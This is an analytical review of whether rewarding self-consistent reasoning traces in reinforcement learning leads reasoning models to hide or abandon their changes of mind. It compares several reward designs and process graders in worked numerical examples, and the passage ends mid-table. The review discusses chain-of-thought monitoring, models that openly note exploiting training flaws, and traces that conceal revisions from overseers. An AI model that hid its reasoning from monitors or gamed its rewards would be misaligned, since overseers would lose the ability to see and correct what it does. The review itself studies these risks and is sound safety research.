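# Does rewarding self-consistent reasoning traces suppress honest, visible changes of mind?

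## What counts as an honest change of mind, and what could make it disappear?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. On a hard mathematics problem, a trace can run to thousands of words, and it often contains false starts, where the model writes down a result, then writes that it was wrong and redoes the work. Developers train these models by rewarding good attempts, and some now add a consistency reward, meaning any reward that rises when a trace agrees with itself, with the model's answer or with other traces. This is meant to make the reasoning sounder, but a trace in which the model corrects itself contains sentences that conflict, so the training might reduce honest corrections along with muddled thinking. People who read traces to oversee a model would then see smooth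 reasoning even where its answer had changed along the way.

No published experiment appears to have trained a model under a penalty for contradictions and then measured changes of answer that don't appear in its reasoning trace. The arguments for and against the idea that such a penalty hides changes of mind therefore rely on indirect evidence about how the rewards work, what happens inside models while they write, and what happened when developers penalized other kinds of content in traces.

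### Traces, rewards and monitors

A reasoning trace is part of the model's computation as well as a record for readers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all leading models, can perform only so many steps of computation in a row before it has to write something down, so a long enough calculation must pass through the text. Models therefore need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, but only tend to do so on easier ones. So training can probably remove corrections from easy problems with little loss of accuracy, but a model can less easily do without a correction that a hard problem requires.

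A monitor is a person or a model that reads traces to detect errors or misconduct. When an automated monitor flags a response, the developer can block it, substitute a safer action or investigate further. Monitoring has some promise because models that exploit flaws in their training tasks often write in the trace that they are doing so, sometimes as bluntly as "Let's hack". Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from the trace what the model is doing and why. Korbak and colleagues consider it fragile because it may depend on how developers currently train models.

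Reasoning models gain much of their skill through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a reward function scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. Attempt *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, receives the "advantage"

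*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and its probability goes up or down accordingly. The Chinese company DeepSeek used groups of 16 to train the model it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). If 4 of 16 attempts are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

If all the attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *RePO* (2025) proposes a modification of GRPO to ease this limitation. When all the attempts tie on correctness, a small extra reward can have a large effect. Suppose all 16 attempts are correct, and 15 of them also collect a bonus for consistent text while one, which corrects itself midway, does not. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the self-correcting attempt gets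 an advantage of nearly −4 whether the bonus is worth 1 point or 0.01. On problems that a model already solves reliably, a text reward far smaller than the correctness reward can therefore determine by itself which traces become more likely.

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or result. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early version of its model, this way, checking answers and the placement of a few formatting tags but putting no constraint on the reasoning. During training, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in the traces. Visible second thoughts can therefore become more common when no reward targets their wording. However, *VeriGate* (2026), a proposal for scoring steps separately, points out that GRPO with an outcome reward gives every step of a trace the same advantage.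 If a model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, training reinforces both the mistake and the correction.

Process supervision scores reasoning steps, either alongside the result or instead of it. The scores often come from a process reward model, which developers train to grade each step, usually for correctness. In the *DeepSeekMath* version, each word's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later steps, so a low score at one step also makes everything before it less likely.

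Designers have a good reason to want more than outcome rewards, because a model can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and training then reinforces the flaw. Shu, Ye and colleagues (2025) call this "lucky success" in *SAIL-RL*. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in programming tasks, where a model's trace can diverge from what the program does, but the model still gets full reward because it happens to guess the correct output. Korbak and colleagues accept that process supervision could make models reason more safely, but they worry that shaping the trace directly might also make it a less faithful record of how the model decides.

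### A correction is not a contradiction

Suppose a model writes a ten-step trace on a problem whose correct answer is A. In step 3 it mistakes a length in feet for a length in metres. Steps 4 and 5 build on the mistake and lead towards a wrong answer, B. In step 6 the model writes that it misread the units and redoes the work, and the trace ends at A. If an observer could stop the model at any point and find out which answer it considered most likely, that answer would be B at every point before step 6. It would be B even before the misreading appears in the text, because the model is already inclined to make it. From the end of step 6 onwards, it would be A.

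The sentences in this trace conflict, since the length cannot be in both metres and feet. But step 6 withdraws the reading in metres, so the commitments that remain at the end are consistent. The same is true of a trace that runs "B", then "that was wrong, A". A revision is a point like step 6, where the trace withdraws or replaces something earlier.

Without the admission in step 6, the same trace would use metres in steps 3 to 5 and feet from step 6 onwards, with neither withdrawn. This unretracted contradiction is a real defect, because a reader cannot tell which figure is meant to hold or whether the switch was deliberate. The two traces differ by perhaps one sentence. A grader that searches for pairs of conflicting statements will find the same pairs in both, and only a grader that tracks withdrawals can tell them apart.

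Not every turning point in a real trace is a revision. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a language model label three kinds of turning point: backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations. Backtracking normally withdraws an earlier statement. A reconsideration may only reopen a question ("perhaps I should check the other option") and leave every earlier statement in place. It then expresses doubt but is not a revision, though it can still be useful to a monitor.

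A written revision is *honest* when it accompanies a change in the model's leading answer, which is what "change of mind" means here. Researchers can estimate the leading answer partway through a trace by cutting the trace off and forcing the model to answer at once, or by using a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. A model can appear to reconsider in writing while its leading answer stays the same. Boppana and colleagues describe a history question on which a probe predicted the final answer with over 90% confidence from the first step, while the model went on to write through all four options three separate times. In a silent revision, the leading answer changes but the change doesn't appear in the trace.

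### Four things called consistency

Papers on training use "consistency" for at least four properties, and a model can have one without the others.

Self-consistency most literally means that the steps don't contradict each other. In *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to interpret emotions in video, sound and text. Their reward penalizes logical and factual inconsistencies in the trace as heavily as it rewards a correct answer. Shu and colleagues use a second model to check, among other things, that the steps don't contradict each other.

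Consistency can also mean steadily favoring one answer. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) collect the different final answers a model gives over many attempts at a problem. They then calculate which of those answers the model gives the highest probability at each step of a given trace. Correct traces tended to move toward their own final answer early and stay there, while incorrect ones fluctuated and converged late. Zhang and colleagues used this pattern to build a reward that needs no answer key. The reward is based on probabilities and does not measure whether sentences conflict, so a trace without contradictions can still score badly if the model's leading answer shifted during writing.

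Agreement between the trace and the final answer is a narrower requirement. *CORA* (2026), which deals with models that reason about both images and text, trains a small classifier to check whether the reasoning supports the answer, and adds the result to the reward. Shu and colleagues include a similar check. This requirement concerns where the reasoning ends up, so a trace may in principle change course several times before it gets there.

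The last form of self-consistency is agreement across separate attempts. In majority voting, the model answers a question many times and the most common answer is chosen. DeepSeek used it only at the answering stage, where it raised R1-Zero's score on the competition problems from 77.9% to 86.7%. Other developers reward attempts during training for matching the majority. Zhang and colleagues object that a model could win such a vote by answering "0" to every problem. The vote counts only final answers, so an attempt that reverses itself six times earns as much reward as a direct one if both end at the most common answer. A variant in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) also uses the traces, scoring each step by whether the traces of other attempts support or contradict it.

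(DeepSeek's later model had a "language consistency" reward as well, but that only encouraged it to keep its trace in one language.)

### Why revisions might become rarer

If a developer adds a consistency reward and then counts fewer revisions, the model may be making fewer mistakes. In the ten-step trace, it would read the length correctly at step 3 and have nothing to correct later, which is the result the designers hope for.

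The model may instead have dropped empty phrases. Citing earlier work, *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes many written "aha moments" and backtracking steps as redundant or illusory, part of loops of self-doubt that lengthen the trace and often worsen performance. If no checking follows "wait, let me double-check", a monitor loses no information when the phrase disappears, and the trace arguably becomes more honest.

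In a silent revision, the leading answer still moves from B to A, but the trace lacks the admission in step 6. Phan and colleagues have shown that current models can do something close to this. They planted arithmetic errors in the traces of three DeepSeek-R1 models on school-level word problems and let each model continue. In 55% to 78% of cases, the error stayed uncorrected in the trace but the final answer was right. Explicit corrections made up less than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a small model from another developer, recovered openly in 42.7% of cases on the same problems and 81.9% on a harder set. The models had not made these errors themselves, however, and in ordinary traces a right answer after wrong reasoning was rare, at 1.9% or less. It is also possible that the models' leading answer never moved to the wrong figure. The experiment therefore shows that a correct answer can coexist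 with an uncorrected trace, but not whether a consistency reward would push models that way.

In early commitment, the model settles on an answer and stops reconsidering even when it should. The ten-step trace would run smoothly to B. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gives some reason to take this seriously. Most of the models it covers often failed to correct errors in their own output, but used far more words of correction when the errors came from outside. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced this blind spot by 89.3% on average. The models were able to correct themselves but had not produced the word that opens a correction, and a reward for smooth text might discourage such words. A model can also persist in an error that is detectable from its own activations. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that told correct traces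 from incorrect ones with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' stated confidence barely differed, averaging 4.87 out of 5 for correct traces and 4.55 for wrong ones.

Of the four cases, only silent revision and early commitment are the feared harm. Silent revision leaves accuracy intact but gives the monitor less information. Early commitment lowers accuracy, mostly on problems where the model's initial lean is wrong. The number of visible revisions falls in all four cases, so telling them apart also requires measuring at least accuracy and how often the leading answer changes within a trace. If the leading answer changes as often as before but the text no longer mentions it, the model is revising silently. If the leading answer has stopped changing too, accuracy on problems with a tempting wrong answer should help to show whether the model now avoids the mistake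 or sticks to it.

Changes of mind are also hard to count. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted an error in one step of a trace, made the model continue from there, and sorted the results into silent bypass, explicit self-correction and error propagation. A search for words such as "wait" and "actually" settled only 59% of cases and got some of those wrong, partly because the planted text could contain such words. They then used a language model to do the sorting, but it labelled anywhere from 4.0% to 89.2% of the continuations that did not follow the error as silent, depending on which of four prompts it was given. Two human readers, working independently on 500 cases with the same definitions, agreed on 97.4% of them. People can therefore draw the distinction reliably, but a reported fall in revisions means little without the instructions used to count them.

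## How do consistency rewards score a trace that corrects itself?

The ten-step trace reaches the right answer, A, after correcting a mistake that pointed to B. Its score depends on what the reward measures. Under one published reward, it scores far below a trace that reaches B without changing direction. Under another, it may score barely above that trace. Rewards that only compare the reasoning with the final answer need not penalize the correction.

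### Steadiness measured by probability

Zhang and colleagues call their reward, which needs no answer key, CoVo (short for consistency and volatility). Its candidate answers are the different final answers in the 16 traces that the model writes for each problem. CoVo divides each trace into steps, for instance at line breaks. Before each step it takes the problem plus everything written so far, which together form a "state", and calculates how far the model is from each candidate:

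*d*(*s*, *y*) = −(1 ÷ |*y*|) × Σⱼ log *p*(*y*ⱼ | *s*, *y*₁, …, *y*ⱼ₋₁)

Here *s* is the state, *y* is a candidate answer and |*y*| is its length in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model writes one at a time. *p* is the probability the model would assign to each token of the answer if it had to answer immediately. More probable answers have smaller distances, and dividing by length keeps long answers from having larger distances just because they contain more tokens. The candidate with the smallest distance is the model's leading answer at that point.

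Consistency (Con) is the share of the trace's states whose nearest candidate is the trace's final answer. Volatility (Vol) is the position of the last state whose nearest candidate is a different answer, divided by the number of states. The simpler version of the reward is Con minus Vol.

State 0 is the problem alone, so the ten-step trace has states 0 to 9. The leading answer is B in states 0 to 5 and A in states 6 to 9. Con is therefore 4/10, Vol is 5/10, and the reward is −0.1. A trace that favors B throughout has a Con of 1, a Vol of 0 and a reward of 1.

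The reward depends on when the leading answer changes, not on whether step 6 contains an admission. If the model left out the words "I misread the units" but its leading answer changed at the same point, the trace would still earn −0.1. In a ten-step trace that switches once, each step of delay lowers the reward by 0.2, from 0.7 for a switch in step 2 to −0.7 for a switch in step 9. Padding also raises the reward. With ten more steps of text after the correction, the trace that switches in step 6 would earn 0.45.

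Late doubts lower the reward especially sharply. Suppose a trace favors A in every state except the last, where a final check briefly makes B look more likely. Con and Vol are both 0.9, so the reward falls from 1 to 0, even though the model returns to A and answers correctly.

Another problem is that every attempt starts from the same state 0. If the model favors a wrong candidate there, only a trace that ends at that candidate can have a Con of 1, so a perfect consistency score guarantees a wrong answer. In the example, a trace that moved to A in its first step would score 0.9, slightly less than the trace that runs smoothly to B.

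Zhang and colleagues used a different formula for their main results. It represents each trace as an arrow whose length is Con and whose angle, in radians, is Vol. The reward is the length of the sum of these arrows, divided by the number of arrows. They argue that this version is less sensitive to outliers, and it gave slightly better accuracy on some benchmarks.

If all the traces have the same volatility, their arrows point the same way and the reward is the average Con. The ten-step trace on its own would earn 0.4 and the trace with a late doubt 0.9. Volatility affects the reward only when it differs between traces, because arrows that point in different directions partly cancel. Since no two angles differ by more than one radian, this can lower the reward by at most about 12%. The reward can rise when a steady trace becomes as volatile as the others. The proof that higher volatility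 lowers the reward depends on the trace's volatility moving away from that of the others. In practice, the arrow version rewards almost nothing but consistency. It penalizes late doubts much less, but the ten-step trace still earns less than half as much as the smooth trace to B.

### Traces with the same answer share a reward

During training, CoVo groups traces by final answer and gives every trace in a group the same reward, which in the simpler version is the group's average. Con and Vol therefore give no direct advantage to a steady trace over a revised one that reaches the same answer. Suppose eight traces move to A in their first step and two reach it by correcting themselves in step 6. All ten receive 0.7, which is more than the two revised traces would receive if they were scored individually.

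The effect reverses when most correct traces reach the answer by revising. Suppose that of 16 attempts, eight reach the correct answer, A, by correcting themselves in step 6, two go straight to A, and six go straight to the wrong answer, B. The simpler version gives each of the ten correct traces 0.1 and each of the six wrong ones 1. The arrow version gives them about 0.49 and 1. Under either version, training makes B more likely and A less likely, even though most attempts were right. The two traces that never made the mistake also receive the lower reward.

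Majority voting would have picked A here. Zhang and colleagues criticize majority voting because it can reinforce a common wrong answer until the model gives it every time, and they prove that this happens in a simplified setting. CoVo is less likely than majority voting to reward a common wrong answer that the model reaches by wavering, but more likely to reward a less common one that the model reaches steadily.

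If all 16 attempts end at A, there is no competing answer, so every trace has a Con of 1 however often its written reasoning changes course. CoVo's consistency term thus neither encourages nor discourages revision when the model gives the same answer every time. A bonus for smooth text, by contrast, can determine which traces GRPO makes more likely in these cases.

The full reward also includes what Zhang and colleagues call a curiosity bonus. It measures how improbable each new step was, and subtracts a penalty intended to keep a few very unlikely tokens from dominating. The purpose is to keep the attempts diverse, because CoVo has nothing to compare once they all agree. An unexpected "that was wrong" after two confident steps is improbable text, so the bonus might offset some of the cost of a revision. An unexpected mistake would earn it as well. (The pseudocode in the appendix omits a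 minus sign from the formula, and a program written that way would reward predictable text instead.)

CoVo reached about the same accuracy as training with an answer key. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the scores compare with those of GRPO as follows:

| Model | Trained with CoVo | Trained with GRPO and correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.2% | 67.4% |
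| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.4% | 78.2% |

If CoVo taught these models to stick with wrong initial answers, the damage was too small to show in overall accuracy, or gains elsewhere made up for it. The paper doesn't report accuracy separately for problems on which the model initially favored a wrong answer, where the damage should appear. The models were also small, and their training responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so they had less room to correct themselves than large reasoning models do.

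CoVo reduced the variety of the model's wording, but less than ordinary outcome rewards did. For Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems, a measure of this variety was 0.150 before training, 0.082 after CoVo and 0.033 after GRPO. This is only weak evidence that the model still revised its reasoning after CoVo, because varied traces could still contain fewer corrections.

### A judge that looks for contradictions

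Luo and colleagues score the text of the trace itself. In their method, TMPO, a language model judges whether the trace contradicts itself or the video, sound or text it is supposed to interpret. A trace that does either receives 0.1 for consistency, and one that does neither receives 1.0. In the total reward, consistency and correctness each have a weight of 1.0, following a template of reasoning steps has 0.4, and using vocabulary about beliefs and intentions has 0.1.

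If correctness is either 0 or 1 and the smaller terms are equal, four outcomes are possible. The last column gives the GRPO advantages in a group that contains one trace of each kind:

| Trace | Correctness | Consistency | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, no contradiction found | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +1.41 |
| Right answer, contradiction found | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | +0.07 |
| Wrong answer, no contradiction found | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.07 |
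| Wrong answer, contradiction found | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.41 |

A right answer with a flagged trace gets only a slightly higher reward than a wrong answer with a clean one. In this group, training would hardly change the probability of either. In other groups, the flagged trace does worse. Luo and colleagues sample eight attempts at a time. If four are right and clean, two are right but flagged, and two are wrong but clean, the advantages are about +1.00, −0.89 and −1.10, so training discourages the flagged right answers almost as strongly as the wrong ones.

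Some of their tasks also give partial credit. An answer that earned 0.8 for correctness but had a flagged trace would total 0.9, less than the 1.0 for a completely wrong answer with a clean trace.

The judge might or might not flag the ten-step trace. The appendix on the reward defines an internal contradiction as one "where the chain contradicts itself". It makes no exception for a statement that the trace later withdraws, and it does not include the judge's instructions. A capable language model might well read "I misread the units" as resolving the conflict. It might also report a contradiction, because the trace does treat the same length as metres and as feet.

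A judge that checks the trace against the input could flag step 3 for treating feet as metres and ignore the correction in step 6. The same check could also catch the smooth trace to B, which is internally consistent but rests on the same misreading. That trace would then earn 0.1 instead of 1.0. The check therefore gives some protection against mistakes that are never corrected, provided the judge notices them.

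Adding the consistency reward did improve accuracy. Luo and colleagues first trained with rewards for structure and correctness, then added consistency, and reported average scores on three levels of emotional reasoning:

| Level | Without the consistency reward | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing emotions | 62.63 | 65.12 |
| Understanding them in context | 61.07 | 64.03 |
| Reasoning about their causes | 59.31 | 62.82 |

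The gain was largest, at about 3.5 points, on the level that requires the most reasoning. This is evidence that such a reward can help. But the judge gives one verdict for both kinds of fault, so the improvement may come mainly from traces that describe the video more accurately. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of penalizing internal contradictions, let alone openly corrected ones. It also doesn't show how much weight the consistency reward needs, because Luo and colleagues varied the weights for structure and vocabulary but left consistency at 1.0.

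They had also trained their model on polished examples before applying this reward. They generated about 10,000 example traces with other language models, had a model rewrite the faulty ones, used another to standardize the wording, and asked two doctoral students to remove the remaining errors and inconsistencies. A model that imitates such examples may write few corrections to begin with, so if its final traces contained almost none, the reward might not be the reason.

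### When an inconsistent trace earns nothing

*FrameThinker* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter penalty. It trains a model to answer questions about long videos, working in turns. The model first sees a few frames from across the video, writes a thought, and then requests frames from a particular segment, asks which frame corresponds to a given time, or answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, plus small bonuses for certain requests made along the way.

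With this reward alone, the model sometimes succeeded by luck. Its reasoning would select one segment, but it would then request another, or it would request the frame at a particular time and then look elsewhere. He and colleagues therefore added a rule-based check that multiplies the whole reward by 1 if the trace passes and by 0 if it fails. A correct answer with an illogical trace then gets the same reward as a wrong answer. Under TMPO's weights, a correct answer with a flagged trace would still get 1.1 out of 2 points.

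Despite the harsher penalty, this check may be easier on changes of mind, because it does not search the text for conflicting statements. A video version of the ten-step trace might examine the wrong scene, recognize the mistake and request a different scene. That trace would pass, since the new request differs from the old one and matches the new thought. The rules cause trouble for two other kinds of second thought:

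- A trace fails if it makes exactly the same request twice, so the model cannot ask for the same frames again to check what it saw.
- After asking for the frame at a given time, the model must make use of the result. If it then realizes that the answer lies elsewhere and changes its plan, the trace can fail even if the new plan is sensible.

The check also operates after training. If a request fails the rule about using earlier results or the rule about matching the thought, the system ends the investigation and instructs the model to answer directly. The system therefore forces the model to commit early when a change of plan counts as illogical under these rules.

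He and colleagues report that the check improved accuracy and made the traces easier to interpret. Another of their experiments bears more directly on how a reward for tidiness might suppress revision. When they added a reward for correctly formatted output, the number of requests for video frames fell rapidly early in training. They attribute the drop to the risk that a formatting error in any request would reduce the reward to zero, whereas the model could safely earn the formatting reward by answering immediately, even if it guessed. A contradiction penalty could have a similar effect, because a model that reopens a question risks contradicting an earlier sentence and can avoid that risk by not reopening it. The experiment did not involve admissions of error, but it shows that a reward for form can discourage exploration that its designers wanted to keep.

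Rewarding the model for more exploration did not solve the problem. With a bonus for each additional turn, the average number of turns rose at first and then collapsed, along with the quality of the reasoning. This happened even when the bonus required a correct final answer.

### Agreement between the reasoning and the answer

Rewards that check only whether a trace supports its final answer, as the classifier in *CORA* does, need not penalize revision. The last steps of the ten-step trace support A, and the model answers A, so the trace should pass even though it contains a correction. It would fail if the model reasoned to A and then answered B.

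This check alone cannot distinguish good reasoning from bad. The smooth trace to B also agrees with its answer, so the designer has to rely on the correctness reward to lower its score. A classifier might also misinterpret the steps that argue for B in a corrected trace and wrongly label the reasoning as not supporting A. Corrected traces would then lose some reward through classifier errors, even though they meet the reward's criterion. Shu and colleagues combine this check with one for contradictions between steps, so the grader's treatment of withdrawn statements matters again.

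Programming tasks offer a firmer standard, because anyone can run the program and compare the trace with what happens. How a reward for matching the program's real behavior would treat a correction depends on which statements it compares. If it compared every value that the model writes down, a wrong value would count against the trace even after the model replaced it. If it compared only the values that still stand at the end, an open correction would cost nothing. (Grading each step separately raises the same difficulty in a more general form.)

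### Silence satisfies one kind of reward, early commitment the other

The rewards rank possible versions of the ten-step trace differently. The table below scores each trace by itself, before CoVo averages over groups and without its curiosity bonus. The text-judge column uses TMPO's weights for correctness and consistency, and assumes that the judge looks only for internal contradictions.

| Version of the trace | CoVo, simpler version | CoVo, arrow version | Correctness plus text judge | Does the reasoning support the answer? |
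|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to A in step 1 and never makes the mistake | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Makes the mistake, admits it in step 6 and ends at A | −0.1 | 0.4 | 2.0 if the judge accepts the withdrawal, otherwise 1.1 | Yes |
| Does the same without the admission | −0.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Changes its leading answer in step 6, but never writes the mistake down | −0.1 | 0.4 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Runs smoothly to B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes |

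If the judge ignores withdrawals, the model has a reason to leave its mistakes out of the trace. A trace that openly corrects itself gets a reward of 1.1, while one that changes course without writing the mistake down gets 2.0. Deleting only the admission would not raise the reward, because the two readings of the length would still conflict. The model would have to leave out the entire first attempt, or write so vaguely that no two sentences contradict each other. If the judge accepts withdrawals, that incentive disappears, and a model that has written down its first attempt has a reason to include the admission, since omitting it lowers the reward from 2.0 to 1.1.

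CoVo gives the same reward to all three versions that change their leading answer in step 6, whatever they disclose, so hiding the change earns nothing extra. The model can score higher only by changing which answer it favors and when. It could favor A sooner, which would be a real improvement, or stay with B, which scores even higher in this example and requires no new ability. It could also name an answer in its first step and spend the rest of the trace defending it, because text that already contains an answer usually makes that answer more probable. CoVo does little to prevent this, because the model being trained also supplies the probabilities, and its traces look more consistent as it becomes more confident in its first answer.

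Checking answers against a key and rewarding correct ones would help the corrected trace, but not always enough. If a developer using the simpler version of CoVo added 1 point for a correct answer, the openly corrected trace would earn 0.9, still less than the 1.0 for the smooth trace to B. With the arrow version, the corrected trace would earn 1.4 and the smooth trace 1.0.

The likely harm therefore depends on the kind of reward. A text judge mainly risks teaching the model to leave its changes of mind out of the trace, so the model may still reconsider without the monitor seeing it. The risk with a reward based on probabilities is that the model stops changing its mind. A text judge can also have this effect, because a model can avoid contradictions by never reconsidering, especially if the correctness reward is weak or the judge often flags honest corrections.

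### Is wavering a sign of bad reasoning?

Some evidence supports these rewards. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, Zhang and colleagues found that correct traces averaged 0.82 for consistency and 0.31 for volatility, while incorrect traces averaged 0.24 and 0.82. The differences were similar on tests of science and common sense. A paper by He and colleagues also shows traces in which the thought and the action are unrelated.

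The ten-step trace falls between the MMLU averages for correct and incorrect traces. Its consistency of 0.4 is closer to the incorrect average, and its volatility of 0.5 is closer to the correct one. Correct traces had an average volatility of 0.31, meaning that the last state favoring another answer came, on average, nearly a third of the way through, though this varied widely between traces. Some changes of mind are evidently a normal part of correct reasoning, even for these small models.

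These averages also combine two kinds of problem. If the model's first impression is right, it can reach the correct answer without wavering, and a trace that wavers has probably gone wrong. If the first impression is wrong, every correct trace has to change course. Steadiness can therefore be a good sign of correctness overall but a bad one on the problems where revision matters. Zhang and colleagues expect wrong answers to earn little reward because the model usually reaches them inconsistently, but this overlooks confident mistakes. Their mathematical argument that training improves the model doesn't rule out such mistakes, since it assumes that the reward ranks the best answer highest and rarely scores wrong traces incorrectly.

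None of the three papers appears to compare the number of revisions before and after training, so their accuracy figures can't show whether honest corrections became rarer. Zhang and colleagues print one sample solution that contains a correction. The problem gives three corners of a parallelogram and asks for the fourth, whose *x*-coordinate must be greater than 7. The first method gives *x* = 6, which the solution identifies as breaking the condition, and a second method gives the correct corner, (8, 9). Solutions of the kind CoVo produces can evidently still include open corrections, but one chosen example doesn't show how often they do.

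## Do step-by-step graders mark down corrected mistakes?

A process reward model scores each step separately, so in principle it can give a low score to a mistake in step 3 and a high score to its correction in step 6. A judge that looks for contradictions gives the whole trace a single verdict. Many existing step-by-step graders don't reliably score mistakes and corrections separately, because they were trained on reasoning that rarely recovered from a mistake. Even when a grader scores each step accurately, an open correction can reduce the trace's reward, depending on how the developer combines the scores.

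### Labels for reasoning that never recovers

Developers use process reward models to choose among finished attempts, pick the next step during a search, or supply rewards in reinforcement learning. These graders' standards come from the labelled steps in their training data.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), from OpenAI, used human labels. Its dataset, PRM800K, has more than 800,000 step labels, but it cuts each solution off at the first wrong step. This suited the models of the time. Yang, He and colleagues explain in *Beyond the First Error* (2025) that models that wrote short traces had little ability to correct themselves, so the steps after a mistake were probably wrong too.

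In one experiment, researchers trained some graders with step labels and others with only a verdict on the whole solution. They used the same solutions for both, with between 1 and 200 per problem. The graders trained with step labels did better at every amount of data.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* also argues that process supervision is safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, and that this reasoning is more likely to be interpretable because the model follows "a human-approved process". But when labeling ends at the first error, people don't judge the corrections that come after it. In the ten-step trace, labelers would approve steps 1 and 2, reject step 3 and stop, so they would not judge the admission in step 6.

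Since human labels are expensive, many developers generate them automatically by a method called Monte Carlo estimation. A model writes *K* different continuations from a given step, and a program checks their final answers:

soft label = number of continuations that reach the correct answer ÷ *K*

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches it, otherwise 0

Math-Shepherd, a widely used dataset of 445,000 traces, has labels of this kind. The method works if wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. But a model that corrects itself can continue from the misreading in step 3, correct it later and still reach A, in which case the method labels step 3 as correct.

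Human labels that stop at the first error contain no examples of a good step after a bad one, while automatic labels based on sampled continuations can miss the bad step. The automatic labels also depend on which model writes the continuations. When Yang and colleagues labelled 1,000 solutions with two different models, the labels matched for only 79% of steps, and agreement was lower for longer solutions.

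### Correct solutions that contain mistakes

Yang and colleagues tested three public graders on two sets of solutions, all of which ended in the right answer. In one set, every step was correct. In the other, the solutions contained mistakes that the model later corrected. The table gives the share of solutions that each grader accepted as correct:

| Grader | Solutions without mistakes | Solutions with corrected mistakes |
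|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd | 79% | 27% |

All three graders did worse on solutions with corrections, and the Math-Shepherd grader rejected nearly three-quarters of them. The paper does not report how many solutions each set contained or how step scores were converted into a verdict on the whole solution. If a solution had to pass at every step, even a perfect grader would reject every corrected solution, because each contains a wrong step. The drop may therefore be partly due to the rule for reaching a verdict, as well as the graders' failure to credit corrections.

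In a second test, on the individual steps of 800 solutions, the Math-Shepherd and Skywork graders accepted only 38% and 35% of the correct steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM accepted 97%, but over a third of the steps it accepted were wrong. It may therefore have done better on corrected solutions partly because it overlooked the mistakes, which would protect honest revisions only by accident.

The labelling method alone does not determine whether a grader is strict or lenient. Yang and colleagues trained another grader on the Math-Shepherd data, and it accepted 99% of correct steps but also many wrong ones.

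### Labelling the steps after a mistake

To train a grader to recognise corrections, Yang and colleagues added two labelling rules. Under *error propagation*, a step that builds on an earlier mistake is also labelled wrong. Under *error cessation*, a step is labelled correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, sound approach. In the ten-step trace, steps 3 to 5 would be labelled wrong and steps 6 to 10 correct.

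One of their labelled traces compares the speeds of five runners. In step 5, the model calculates a runner's speed as 4 ÷ 2.5 = 0.625, when the answer is 1.6. Steps 7 and 8 both begin with "Wait" and recheck the work, but they confirm the wrong figure, so each gets a 0. In step 9, the model writes that 0.625 is wrong and recalculates, which earns a 1. The rules therefore reward successful corrections, but not every phrase that sounds like one. They don't specifically reward candor, because a step that quietly starts again with a sound method gets the same label as one that admits the mistake.

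The labels came from o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Human checkers found that 96.3% of its step judgments were sound, compared with 66.8% for GPT-4o, so applying these rules well requires a capable judge. Yang and colleagues used about 1.7 million labelled samples to train a grader that accepted 81% of correct steps, and 85% of the steps it accepted were correct. None of the five other graders balanced these two measures as well.

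The new grader was also better at choosing answers on MATH-500. When it picked the best of 64 attempts at each problem, it was right 81.6% of the time, against 77.8% for the next-best grader. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), it tied with the Math-Shepherd grader at 26.7%. These choices depended only on the score of the last step, so they provide little evidence about how the grader treated earlier corrections.

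Yang and colleagues also tested whether labels after the first mistake help. They trained one grader on complete solutions and another on the same solutions cut off at the first mistake. When choosing from 64 attempts, the first scored 79.2% on MATH-500 and the second 78.0%. That gap disappeared when the second grader had extra solutions to make up for the missing labels. On AIME, the first grader still led by 23.3% to 16.7%, a difference of two questions out of 30. Labelling the steps after the first mistake makes better use of each solution, but it had only a modest effect on choosing answers.

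### The same step scores can produce very different rewards

Suppose an accurate grader gives steps 3 to 5 of the ten-step trace 0.1 each and the other seven steps 0.95 each. To rank or reward whole traces, the developer has to combine these scores. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, list the product, minimum, maximum and average as options, and Yang and colleagues used the last step. The maximum is 0.95 even for a trace that ends at B, but the other rules differ sharply:

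| Rule | Never makes the mistake | Corrects it in step 6 | Runs smoothly to B |
|---|---|---|---|
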